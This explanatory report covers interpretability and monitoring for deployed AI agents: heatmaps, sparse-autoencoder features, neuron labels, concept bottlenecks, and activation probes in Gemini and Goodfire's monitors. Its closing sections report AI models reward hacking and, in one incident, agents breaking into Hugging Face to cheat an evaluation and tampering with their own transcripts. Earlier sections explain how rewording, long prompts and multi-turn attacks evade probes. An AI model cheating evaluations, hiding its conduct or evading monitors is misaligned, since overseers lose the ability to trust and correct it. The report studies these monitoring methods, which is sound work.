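Nobody had described the biased models' fault to the clinicians in the JAMA experiment. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) had already studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-ray.

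They built such models on purpose. In one training set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty if making the same change to other images switched its answer to the associated class more than 85 per cent of the time.

When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. The blurred background was much harder to detect. If the images had no tag, the heatmaps did not clearly show that the model was faulty. Heatmaps for sound models also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag although those models ignored it.

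Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median answer was 4 for a faulty model shown without an explanation. Heatmaps lowered it to 3, whether or not the researchers had told people about possible shortcuts.

The median fell to 2 only in the group that knew about the possible shortcuts and saw the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects a model's output. Explanations made people more doubtful, but led them to reject the model only when they knew what to look for and had a tool that tested for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It scores the explanation methods themselves, though,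 and a person would still have to notice the signal and act on it.

### An explanation that did reduce over-reliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

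In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. The route made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the highlighted route saves little effort. In a large maze, following the route is far quicker than searching for the exit. When they gave the same route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which take more work to follow, over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

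In the maze task, a route through a wall shows that the AI has not found a way out, whereas a bright patch over the spine in an X-ray does not show that the patient is free of pneumonia. The clinician has to infer that the model is using a shortcut, disregard its prediction and then make the diagnosis unaided, so the heatmap saves no work. The maze experiments also favoured explanations because the researchers made sure every wrong answer contained a visible mistake, which no provider can promise.

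Highlighted phrases in a customer's message are more like the X-ray heatmap than the maze route. But if the agent recommends refusing a refund because the order arrived 41 days ago and the policy allows 30, staff can check both numbers in seconds. The firm can supply that kind of explanation from its own order database, without access to the model's internals.

### Evidence since 2025

Language models usually explain their answers in words, even when nobody asks. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on 308 people answering difficult factual questions. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. An explanation meant details supporting the answer, which did not necessarily describe how the model had reached it.

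| What people saw | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true outside an experiment. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one.

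People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictions seem to have let people see the error without knowing the correct answer.

Recent studies of clinicians mostly find that a model's prediction changes decisions much more than the explanation added to it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier scans the model had matched to the new one. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so this experiment mainly tested whether clinicians would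 accept good advice.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The heatmap's contribution was again not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as at low risk of bias.

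*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review, includes a study in which explanations did make clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. It also notes cases where clinicians relied too much on the model when they found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time. Explanations can help, but a deployer has no good reason to assume that a particular one will.

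An alternative is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. The Michigan group tested this with 259 clinicians, without explanations, in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). For conditions the model got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw the wrong prediction. When the system hid the prediction and displayed a message leaving the decision to them, accuracy was 55 per cent.

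Hiding predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians failed to treat 42 per cent of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31 per cent without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Their system also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no working product could do. If the kettle firm's agent passes difficult cases to staff without a recommendation, the firm should check how staff interpret the missing recommendation.

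Warnings take less work to provide than explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions in a simulated diagnosis task. The disease and the tissue samples were fictitious, so this is only weak evidence about experienced clinicians.

### What a deployer should measure

A survey in which users say they like a provider's explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help them catch errors. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated how well answers were justified on a scale from 1 to 7. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, the ratings were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Answers with neither an explanation nor sources were rated below 3, so people preferred explanations even when the answer was wrong.

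Confidence is also an unreliable sign that an explanation helps. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians became slightly but significantly more confident when they saw explanations, but their estimates did not improve significantly. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, while some of the others got worse, so users' opinions do provide some information. But the study had only ten clinicians, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit.

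Even overall accuracy can mislead, because an explanation can raise it while making people worse at catching the model's mistakes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without sources raised people's accuracy from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent when the model was right, and lowered it from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent when it was wrong. If the model were right nine times out of ten, overall accuracy would rise from about 63 to 72 per cent.

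The firm should therefore count the two kinds of case separately. It could give 20 staff 50 past refund requests each, all with known correct outcomes, including 15 where the agent had recommended the wrong one. Half the staff, chosen at random, would see the highlighted phrases, so each group would make 150 decisions on wrong recommendations. If staff overrule about 40 per cent of wrong recommendations without highlighting, a difference between the groups of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance. Allowing for differences between individual staff raises that threshold somewhat. A test of this size would miss an effect as small as the one in the JAMA experiment, but it could detect an improvement large enough to justify a higher refund limit.

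## Selling access to a model's features: Goodfire's Ember and Rakuten's personal-data detector

A firm that does no interpretability research could pay another company to study a model's internals. Goodfire, an interpretability company founded in 2024, began selling access to models' features that December, according to Contrary Research. Its product, Ember, was an online interface to two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had trained sparse autoencoders on both models and labelled the features, so customers could work with concepts such as "conciseness" without handling any weights.

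### What an Ember customer received

Customers of Goodfire's Ember could send text to a hosted Llama model and see which features the text had activated, as well as the model's reply. Goodfire's quickstart guide explains how to search for features relevant to a task, edit them, and save the edited model as a variant.

Editing a feature to change a model's behaviour is called steering. The usual method adds a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the activations:

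h′ = h + αd.

If h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the direction labelled "conciseness" is (0.6, 0.8, 0.0) and α = 2, the new activations are (3.2, 0.6, 0.5), and the model continues its computation with those values. If the label is right, the replies should get shorter.

AI Engineer, a conference organiser, describes a 2025 demonstration in which Mark Bissell of Goodfire examined a Llama model's failure to keep information confidential, then steered a feature to change the behaviour. AI Engineer also notes that fixing one failure is a narrower result than the software-style guarantees Goodfire hopes for.

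Customers could also build classifiers from features. In its launch post, Goodfire reports that it sorted financial text by sentiment with 75 per cent accuracy, using three features labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". That accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline, because if two thirds of the texts were positive, always guessing "positive" would be right 67 per cent of the time. Goodfire also claims that it made the model much harder to trick, without reducing its performance or speed, by turning up a refusal feature whenever a jailbreak pattern appeared.

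Before the release, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the catalogue, and safety researchers had to ask for access to them. A kettle firm looking for a feature that responds to attempted fraud might not have found one.

Ember avoided the difficulty, raised in earlier sections, of knowing whether the model examined is the one that answers. Goodfire both ran the model and computed its features, so a customer who trusted its servers could be confident that the two were the same. Outsiders could also check the features, because Goodfire published its autoencoders for layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger one, and Meta publishes the weights. But the firm would have had to run its agent on Llama to benefit from any of this.

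The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded research facility in the United States, runs researchers' experiments on large open models. Researchers submit their experiments as code and receive the results. They can record or alter a model's activations without owning the hardware, but they have to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. Ember customers relied on Goodfire's labels instead.

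A notice dated February 2026 on Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* says that the company has deprecated Ember's feature interface, so customers should no longer build on it. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that steering through the first interface had worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of a task).

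Goodfire's newer platform, Silico, is available on request. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers it to companies that train or fine-tune their own models, which excludes firms that only buy access to a model. Goodfire also sells monitors for models in use, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists it as one of four outside assessors.

### Rakuten's detector

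Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, worked with Goodfire on the best-documented commercial use of these features. Rakuten's AI agent sends customers' messages to outside model providers, and the company wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses first.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that runs on a "sidecar", a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B used only to read messages. The detector uses the sidecar's activations, not those of the model that answers the customer. The software splits each message into chunks of up to 128 tokens and records the sidecar's activations at layer 12. A sparse autoencoder turns each token's activations into 32,768 feature values, nearly all of them zero. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number,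 an email address or none of these. Because the detector labels individual tokens, the software can remove "Aiko Tanaka" from a complaint and keep the rest.

The team trained on messages that a language model had invented, to avoid using customers' real data. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data, so it could not tell how far the invented messages differed from real ones. The team then compared several methods, partly on real messages from Rakuten's service. The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that a method finds. An exact match means marking exactly the right tokens, and a partial match means marking at least half of them.

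| Compared with | Result for the classifier on features |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on raw activations | Higher recall on real messages, but lower scores on English-only synthetic data |
| Attention probes, which combine information from several tokens | Higher recall on real messages |
| DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task | Equal on exact matches, worse on partial matches |
| The same Llama model, prompted to find personal data | F1 score of 96 per cent against 51 per cent |
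| GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, prompted to find personal data | Comparable performance at about a tenth and a five-hundredth of the cost |

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score of 96 per cent does not show how much personal data the detector misses. With 92.3 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall, it would miss nothing, but with those two figures swapped, it would have the same F1 score and miss nearly 8 items in every 100. A retailer that wants to avoid leaks should ask for the detector's recall on the retailer's own messages.

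The marketing is also less careful than the research. Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users* advertises "best-in-class recall", but in the company's research post the fine-tuned DeBERTa model did as well as Goodfire's detector on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire says in the same post that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. The argument for the sidecar is that a business already running one can add more classifiers at almost no extra cost, without affecting its existing ones.

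All these figures come from the people who built the detector. But Rakuten was in a much better position than most buyers of interpretability, because it held real messages and could count how many items the detector missed. It did not need to know whether the sidecar uses its address feature for anything, because detection only required the feature to be associated with addresses.

The kettle firm could copy this design to detect fraud. It could run an open model beside its agent, train a classifier on invented attempts to trick the agent, and test it on past refund requests with known outcomes. Because the classifier would not depend on the agent's model, it would keep working when the provider updated that model, but the firm would not learn from it why the agent pays or refuses refunds.

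### Why raw activations usually do better

Rakuten's result was an exception. Deng told Latent Space that Goodfire had tried classifiers on features for several tasks, including detecting harmful intent and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and that classifiers on raw activations did better in many cases.

We should expect this because an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain information that the activations lack. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction h ≈ Dz is only approximate. Suppose fraudulent messages differ from honest ones by a small shift in a direction that the dictionary does not cover. With enough labelled examples, a probe on h can find that direction, but a classifier that uses only z cannot. The dictionary may also split one concept across many entries. Vibhu Sapra, one of the podcast's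 hosts, guessed that hallucination would be split across about 20 features.

Features can still help when the training examples are few, mislabelled or unlike real messages. A classifier trained on thousands of raw activations can learn patterns specific to the training set, such as the punctuation a language model tends to use in made-up addresses. If the dictionary already has a feature that responds to addresses in general, the classifier has less to learn and is less likely to rely on those patterns.

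This fits what happened at Rakuten, although Goodfire has not established the cause. The research post suggests that the gap between invented and real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. It also gives three other possible causes: the dictionary was smaller (8 times as long as the list of activations, where most earlier work used 32), the labels applied to single tokens instead of whole prompts, and the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. When the team deliberately mislabelled between 1 and 50 per cent of the personal data in the training set, the classifiers on features generally held up better, even in English. Deng attributed the features' advantage at Rakuten to noisy data, and said they had shown no such advantage where the data was good.

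Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a more negative conclusion in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Probes on raw activations generalised better to new kinds of message than classifiers on features, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on narrower problems where researchers can measure progress. That was a judgement about where research effort is most useful, and it leaves open whether any particular feature describes the model correctly.

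### Labels that fit the text but not the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by replacing a model's weights with random numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by Thomas Heap and colleagues, reports a similar test of features. They trained autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as high on an automatic measure of interpretability as features from trained models.

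A random network still receives real text, so one of its features can respond reliably to the word "refund" because the word is there. A label that fits such a feature describes the text accurately but gives no information about what the model has learned. That would be good enough for Rakuten, which is looking for personal data in the text, but not for a provider that says "the agent considered the customer's deadline", which is a claim about the model's reasoning.

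A feature's label can also stop applying when the wording changes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 most active features in five small open models before and after rewording a sentence. Its measure divides the number of features on both lists by the number on either, so two lists that share 16 features score 16/24, or 0.67.

Replacing one word with a synonym gave an average score of 0.66 across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, which means about 16 of the 20 features remained. In the much older GPT-2, the score was 0.37, or about 11 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the score fell to 0.42 for Llama and 0.13 for GPT-2. In one example, rephrasing a sentence about cultivating a pathogen changed its leading features to ones about workplace culture, and a safety check that relied on those features would have let the request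 through.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21 per cent of the cases where only one word had changed, and a faithful description should change when the model's behaviour does. Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's autoencoder to cope with reworded input. This cut the largest error they could not rule out by about 90 per cent, but they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive any rewording they allowed for.

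The problem is worse for a fraud detector than for Rakuten's personal-data detector, because a customer who types an address is not trying to hide it, while a fraudster can reword a message until the detector no longer flags it. The kettle firm should therefore include reworded versions of known frauds in its tests.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because the model's own neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron in a language model computes one number for each token, and the model multiplies that number by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to its running state. Many neurons responded to things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

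In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who helped to discover such neurons and now works at Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that the field has misread them. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. A neuron can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, count these two "poles" separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main job. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent, but it used a different model and different criteria. Cammarata acknowledges that the newer figure depends on where the auditor draws the line between one job and two.

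*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes sharp criticism of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 negative results, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

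Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Its predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations, although an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs, such as the few messages in which someone is deceiving an agent.

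They then traced what made each neuron activate and what later parts of the model did with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
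- The researchers switched a neuron off and filled in its values from the description alone. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they considered repairable.
- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most relevant to faithfulness, because it uses the description inside the model and measures whether the model still behaves as before. It is easier to read too much into the first. Suppose a neuron activates in one customer message out of every thousand, and predictions from its description are wrong 5 per cent of the time, both when the neuron activates and when it doesn't. In 100,000 messages, the predictions would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly pick out 4,995 others.

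These results partly answer Potts, because the claim now rests on experiments that others can repeat on an open model. They do much less to answer Hilton, since a description of every neuron would still not explain how thousands of them combine to produce a refusal. Cammarata has conceded that the importance of combinations is an open question.

Researchers outside Goodfire have found partial support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) estimates that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Shone and Dunlap worked at Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, so the two groups are not entirely independent.

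Their opening example shows how a label can mislead even without an autoencoder. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John", whether that means the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description, written from the passages that activate the neuron, does not mention "John". Anyone who relied on that description would know when the neuron is active but not how it affects the model's output.

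Readable neurons are not necessarily the best detectors, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They were more useful to an auditor looking for behaviour that someone had hidden in a model by fine-tuning it, but that auditor needs the weights. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

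### Models built around named concepts

The company Guide Labs takes another approach with Clarity, introduced in June 2026. It builds the model around named concepts from the start, rather than labelling the parts of a finished model.

A simple model of this general type, often called a concept bottleneck, first gives the input a score for each concept and then computes its output from those scores alone. Suppose such a model decides on refunds with

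refund score = 1.2 × (goods faulty) − 0.9 × (deadline passed) − 2.0 × (fraud suspected).

For a customer whose concept scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 0.4, the result is 1.2 − 0.18 − 0.8 = 0.22. If the model approves a refund whenever the result is above zero, she gets one. If her fraud score had been 0.6, the result would have been −0.18 and she would not have. Anyone who can see the concept scores can work out this counterfactual with a calculator, whereas such claims about a single customer are hard to support for an ordinary model.

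The calculation is meaningful only to the extent that the concept names are accurate. The model learns "fraud suspected" from labelled examples, so, like a probe, it may be measuring an angry tone instead. The final step would then use the number correctly, but the number would have the wrong name, and the firm would tell an angry but honest customer that it suspected her of fraud. Naming concepts in advance therefore moves the labelling problem to an earlier stage of training without removing it.

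A language model also needs far more concepts than anyone can list. If its designers add an unnamed channel for the rest, the named concepts explain only part of the output. The design is most informative when the seller publishes how much of each output passes through the named concepts and how accurately each concept responds to text not used in training.

If the interface returns the concept scores, a deployer can test whether the concepts are named accurately without holding the weights. The kettle firm could send the model pairs of messages that differ only in tone, and pairs that differ only in whether the story is true, and see which difference changes the fraud score.

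## Probes that watch a model at work: Google's in Gemini and Goodfire's on Baseten

A probe takes little enough computation to run on every message a model receives. The model already computes its activations in order to answer, so the only extra work is running a small classifier on them. Having a comparably capable language model read every message instead could double the cost of the service.

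Google uses probes in Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. Goodfire sells probes to customers of Baseten, which hosts open models. The technique is much the same, but Google decides what its probes detect and what happens when they detect it, while Goodfire's customers make those choices themselves.

### How Google trained its probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind built probes to detect harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team focused on requests for help with cyberattacks, partly because these are hard to tell from legitimate security work. For example, a security engineer who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning an attack.

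Like the fraud probe in the opening example, theirs learned from labelled prompts and read a single layer, near the middle of the model. Each probe gives every token a score, combines the scores into one for the whole prompt, and turns that into a probability p. Training minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the prompts,

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. If p is 0.77, the penalty is 0.26 when the prompt is an attack and 1.47 when it is harmless. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts.

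The team then had to choose a threshold. Attacks are rare, and Google wants almost never to flag an ordinary user, so the team weighted the errors differently: 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks, and 2 for flagging harmless questions about security. A kettle firm worried about £500 refunds might choose very different weights.

### Why long inputs broke the early designs

The team trained its probes mostly on short prompts because the activations for long ones take so much memory. Training one probe design on long prompts cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the team tested the probes on long prompts in which it hid a short request among whole code repositories.

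The simplest probe averages the token scores. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −1. With 100 other tokens, the average is 3.5, so a probe that flags anything above zero catches the attack. With 900,000 other tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses it.

An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight in the average. Even if each attack token counted 400 times as much as an ordinary one, 100 of them would have only about 4 per cent of the total weight in the long prompt, and the score would still be about −0.6.

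Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by chance, the chance of at least one such token is 0.02 per cent in a 200-token message and 59 per cent in a 900,000-token prompt.

The team selected a design that averages the scores within every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If one stray token scores 8 and the other nine score −1, the average is −0.1, while ten attack tokens in a row that each score 8 average 8. The real probe also weights the tokens within each run. The table shows how the designs performed, in per cent.

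| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, using only the highest scores | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 44.0 | 17.5 |
| Runs of ten tokens (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
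| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

The selected design performs almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without the extra computation that such training requires. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several messages, which is how a customer would usually try to manipulate a refund agent. The team also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the better ones. Both of the designs that the team examined further had come to rely on the highest scores.

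A single summary figure would have hidden the failure on long prompts. The plain average missed 99.1 per cent of long attacks, but its weighted error over all the tests was 6.2 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the selected design. A buyer should therefore ask for results on each kind of input. The kettle firm's agent may read a returns policy, an order history and a long email thread along with a customer's two-line attack, so a test on those two lines alone would be weak evidence about the agent in use.

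### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

Google's researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model reads the rest. If the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, the system would let through a message that scored 0.05 and flag one that scored 0.97. The customer's message from the opening example, which scored 0.77, would go to the language model.

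A probe and a language model can be more accurate together than either is alone because they make different mistakes. In one setting, Kramár and colleagues sent 8 per cent of prompts to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone. They estimated that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The probe alone was more than 10,000 times cheaper than the language models.

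The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers compared different thresholds directly on the test prompts, which can make the best one look better than it is. They argue that this matters little because they varied only one setting.

### What a business building on Gemini can learn

The DeepMind researchers write for other developers of leading models. They report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. They do not discuss what a deployer learns when a probe flags one of its users, or which design and threshold Google chose for the live service.

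The paper is still useful to a deployer because it shows that Google tested probes on inputs unlike the training data and published the bad results along with the good ones. A probe in the live service also reads the activations of the model that is answering, so nobody has to show that a laboratory copy matches the served one. However, the published error rates are for probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and may not apply to a later model, which has different activations.

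How much these errors matter depends on the deployer's business. The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 per cent of harmless security questions. The kettle firm's customers rarely ask about either. But if a company sells a Gemini-based assistant to security engineers, the probe could flag 67 of every 1,000 legitimate questions before any second check. The weights of 50, 5 and 2 also reflect Google's priorities rather than that company's.

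These probes also don't address the kettle firm's main worry. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle is cracked isn't asking for help with a cyberattack, so there is no reason to expect a probe for cyberattacks to flag the conversation.

### Goodfire's monitors on Baseten

On October 8, 2026, Goodfire launched monitors that businesses can use through Baseten. The customer chooses what to watch for and what happens when the monitor flags something, so a business can have a probe running on the model it uses without holding the weights.

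Goodfire's published figures are for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI and offered through Baseten. According to Goodfire, the monitor caught 93 per cent of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5 per cent of harmless ones. It cost about $185 per million exchanges, while the external monitors in the comparison cost between $5,420 and about $200,000.

The error rates are per session and the costs are per exchange, so a buyer has to convert one to the other. If sessions average 20 exchanges, monitoring a million of them costs about $3,700 with Goodfire's probe and between $108,400 and $4 million with the external monitors. The cheapest external monitor costs about 29 times as much as the probe.

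Because Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, another laboratory could train its own probe on the model, test it on its own hacking sessions and see whether it gets similar results. Outsiders cannot do this with Gemini. The kettle firm could not easily do it with Kimi K3 either, because the model has about 3 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), which would fill about 3 terabytes at one byte each.

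The model may also change before anyone finishes such a check. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on October 23, fifteen days after Goodfire's launch. A new test would be needed to show whether the 93 per cent figure holds for the new model.

### Probes for cheating by the model

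Three weeks before the launch, Goodfire had published research on using probes to detect misconduct by the model instead of its users. A model is reward hacking when it earns its training reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, if a provider rewards a customer-service agent for every complaint it closes, the agent might learn to mark complaints as resolved without solving the customers' problems.

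Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of AI agents. The researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the test. Their examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. An agent can do the last of these without cheating, so the rate depends partly on how broadly one defines reward hacking.

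To find a signal inside the models, the researchers used simple invented examples of code. They took the average activations on examples with reward hacking and subtracted the average on examples without it:

d = mean(h, with hacking) − mean(h, without hacking).

If the averages were (1.4, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5), the direction d would be (1.0, −0.4, 0.0). New activations of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) would score h·d = 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. Finding d this way is simpler than training a probe because it takes only two averages and a subtraction.

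The team then looked for the internet passages that scored highest. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another described an AI agent that hid information in an image so it could cheat at its task later. Neither resembles the invented code, which is good evidence that the direction picks up more than a quirk of those examples.

It is weaker evidence for the title's claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking. The passages show that the direction responds to cheating as a topic. It would probably activate in a model that represented its own conduct as cheating, but it might also activate in a model reading a customer's complaint about rigged energy ratings. A deployer should include such complaints among the harmless sessions in a test.

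Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. The case for looking inside a model is strongest when its text may be misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so a monitor that relied on those transcripts could have missed what happened.

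### When one session in a thousand is malicious

A monitor that catches 93 per cent of attacks and flags 5.5 per cent of harmless sessions sounds accurate. Whether a particular flag is likely to be right also depends on how common attacks are. If c is the share of attacks caught, f the share of harmless sessions flagged and p the share of sessions that are attacks, then

share of flags that are right = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

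If 1 session in 1,000 is malicious, a million sessions contain 1,000 attacks. The monitor catches 930 of them and misses 70. It also flags 5.5 per cent of the 999,000 harmless sessions, or 54,945. Only 930 of the 55,875 flags, about 1.7 per cent, are correct.

| Malicious sessions | Attacks caught, per million sessions | Attacks missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93,000 | 7,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
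| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 700 | 54,450 | 15% |
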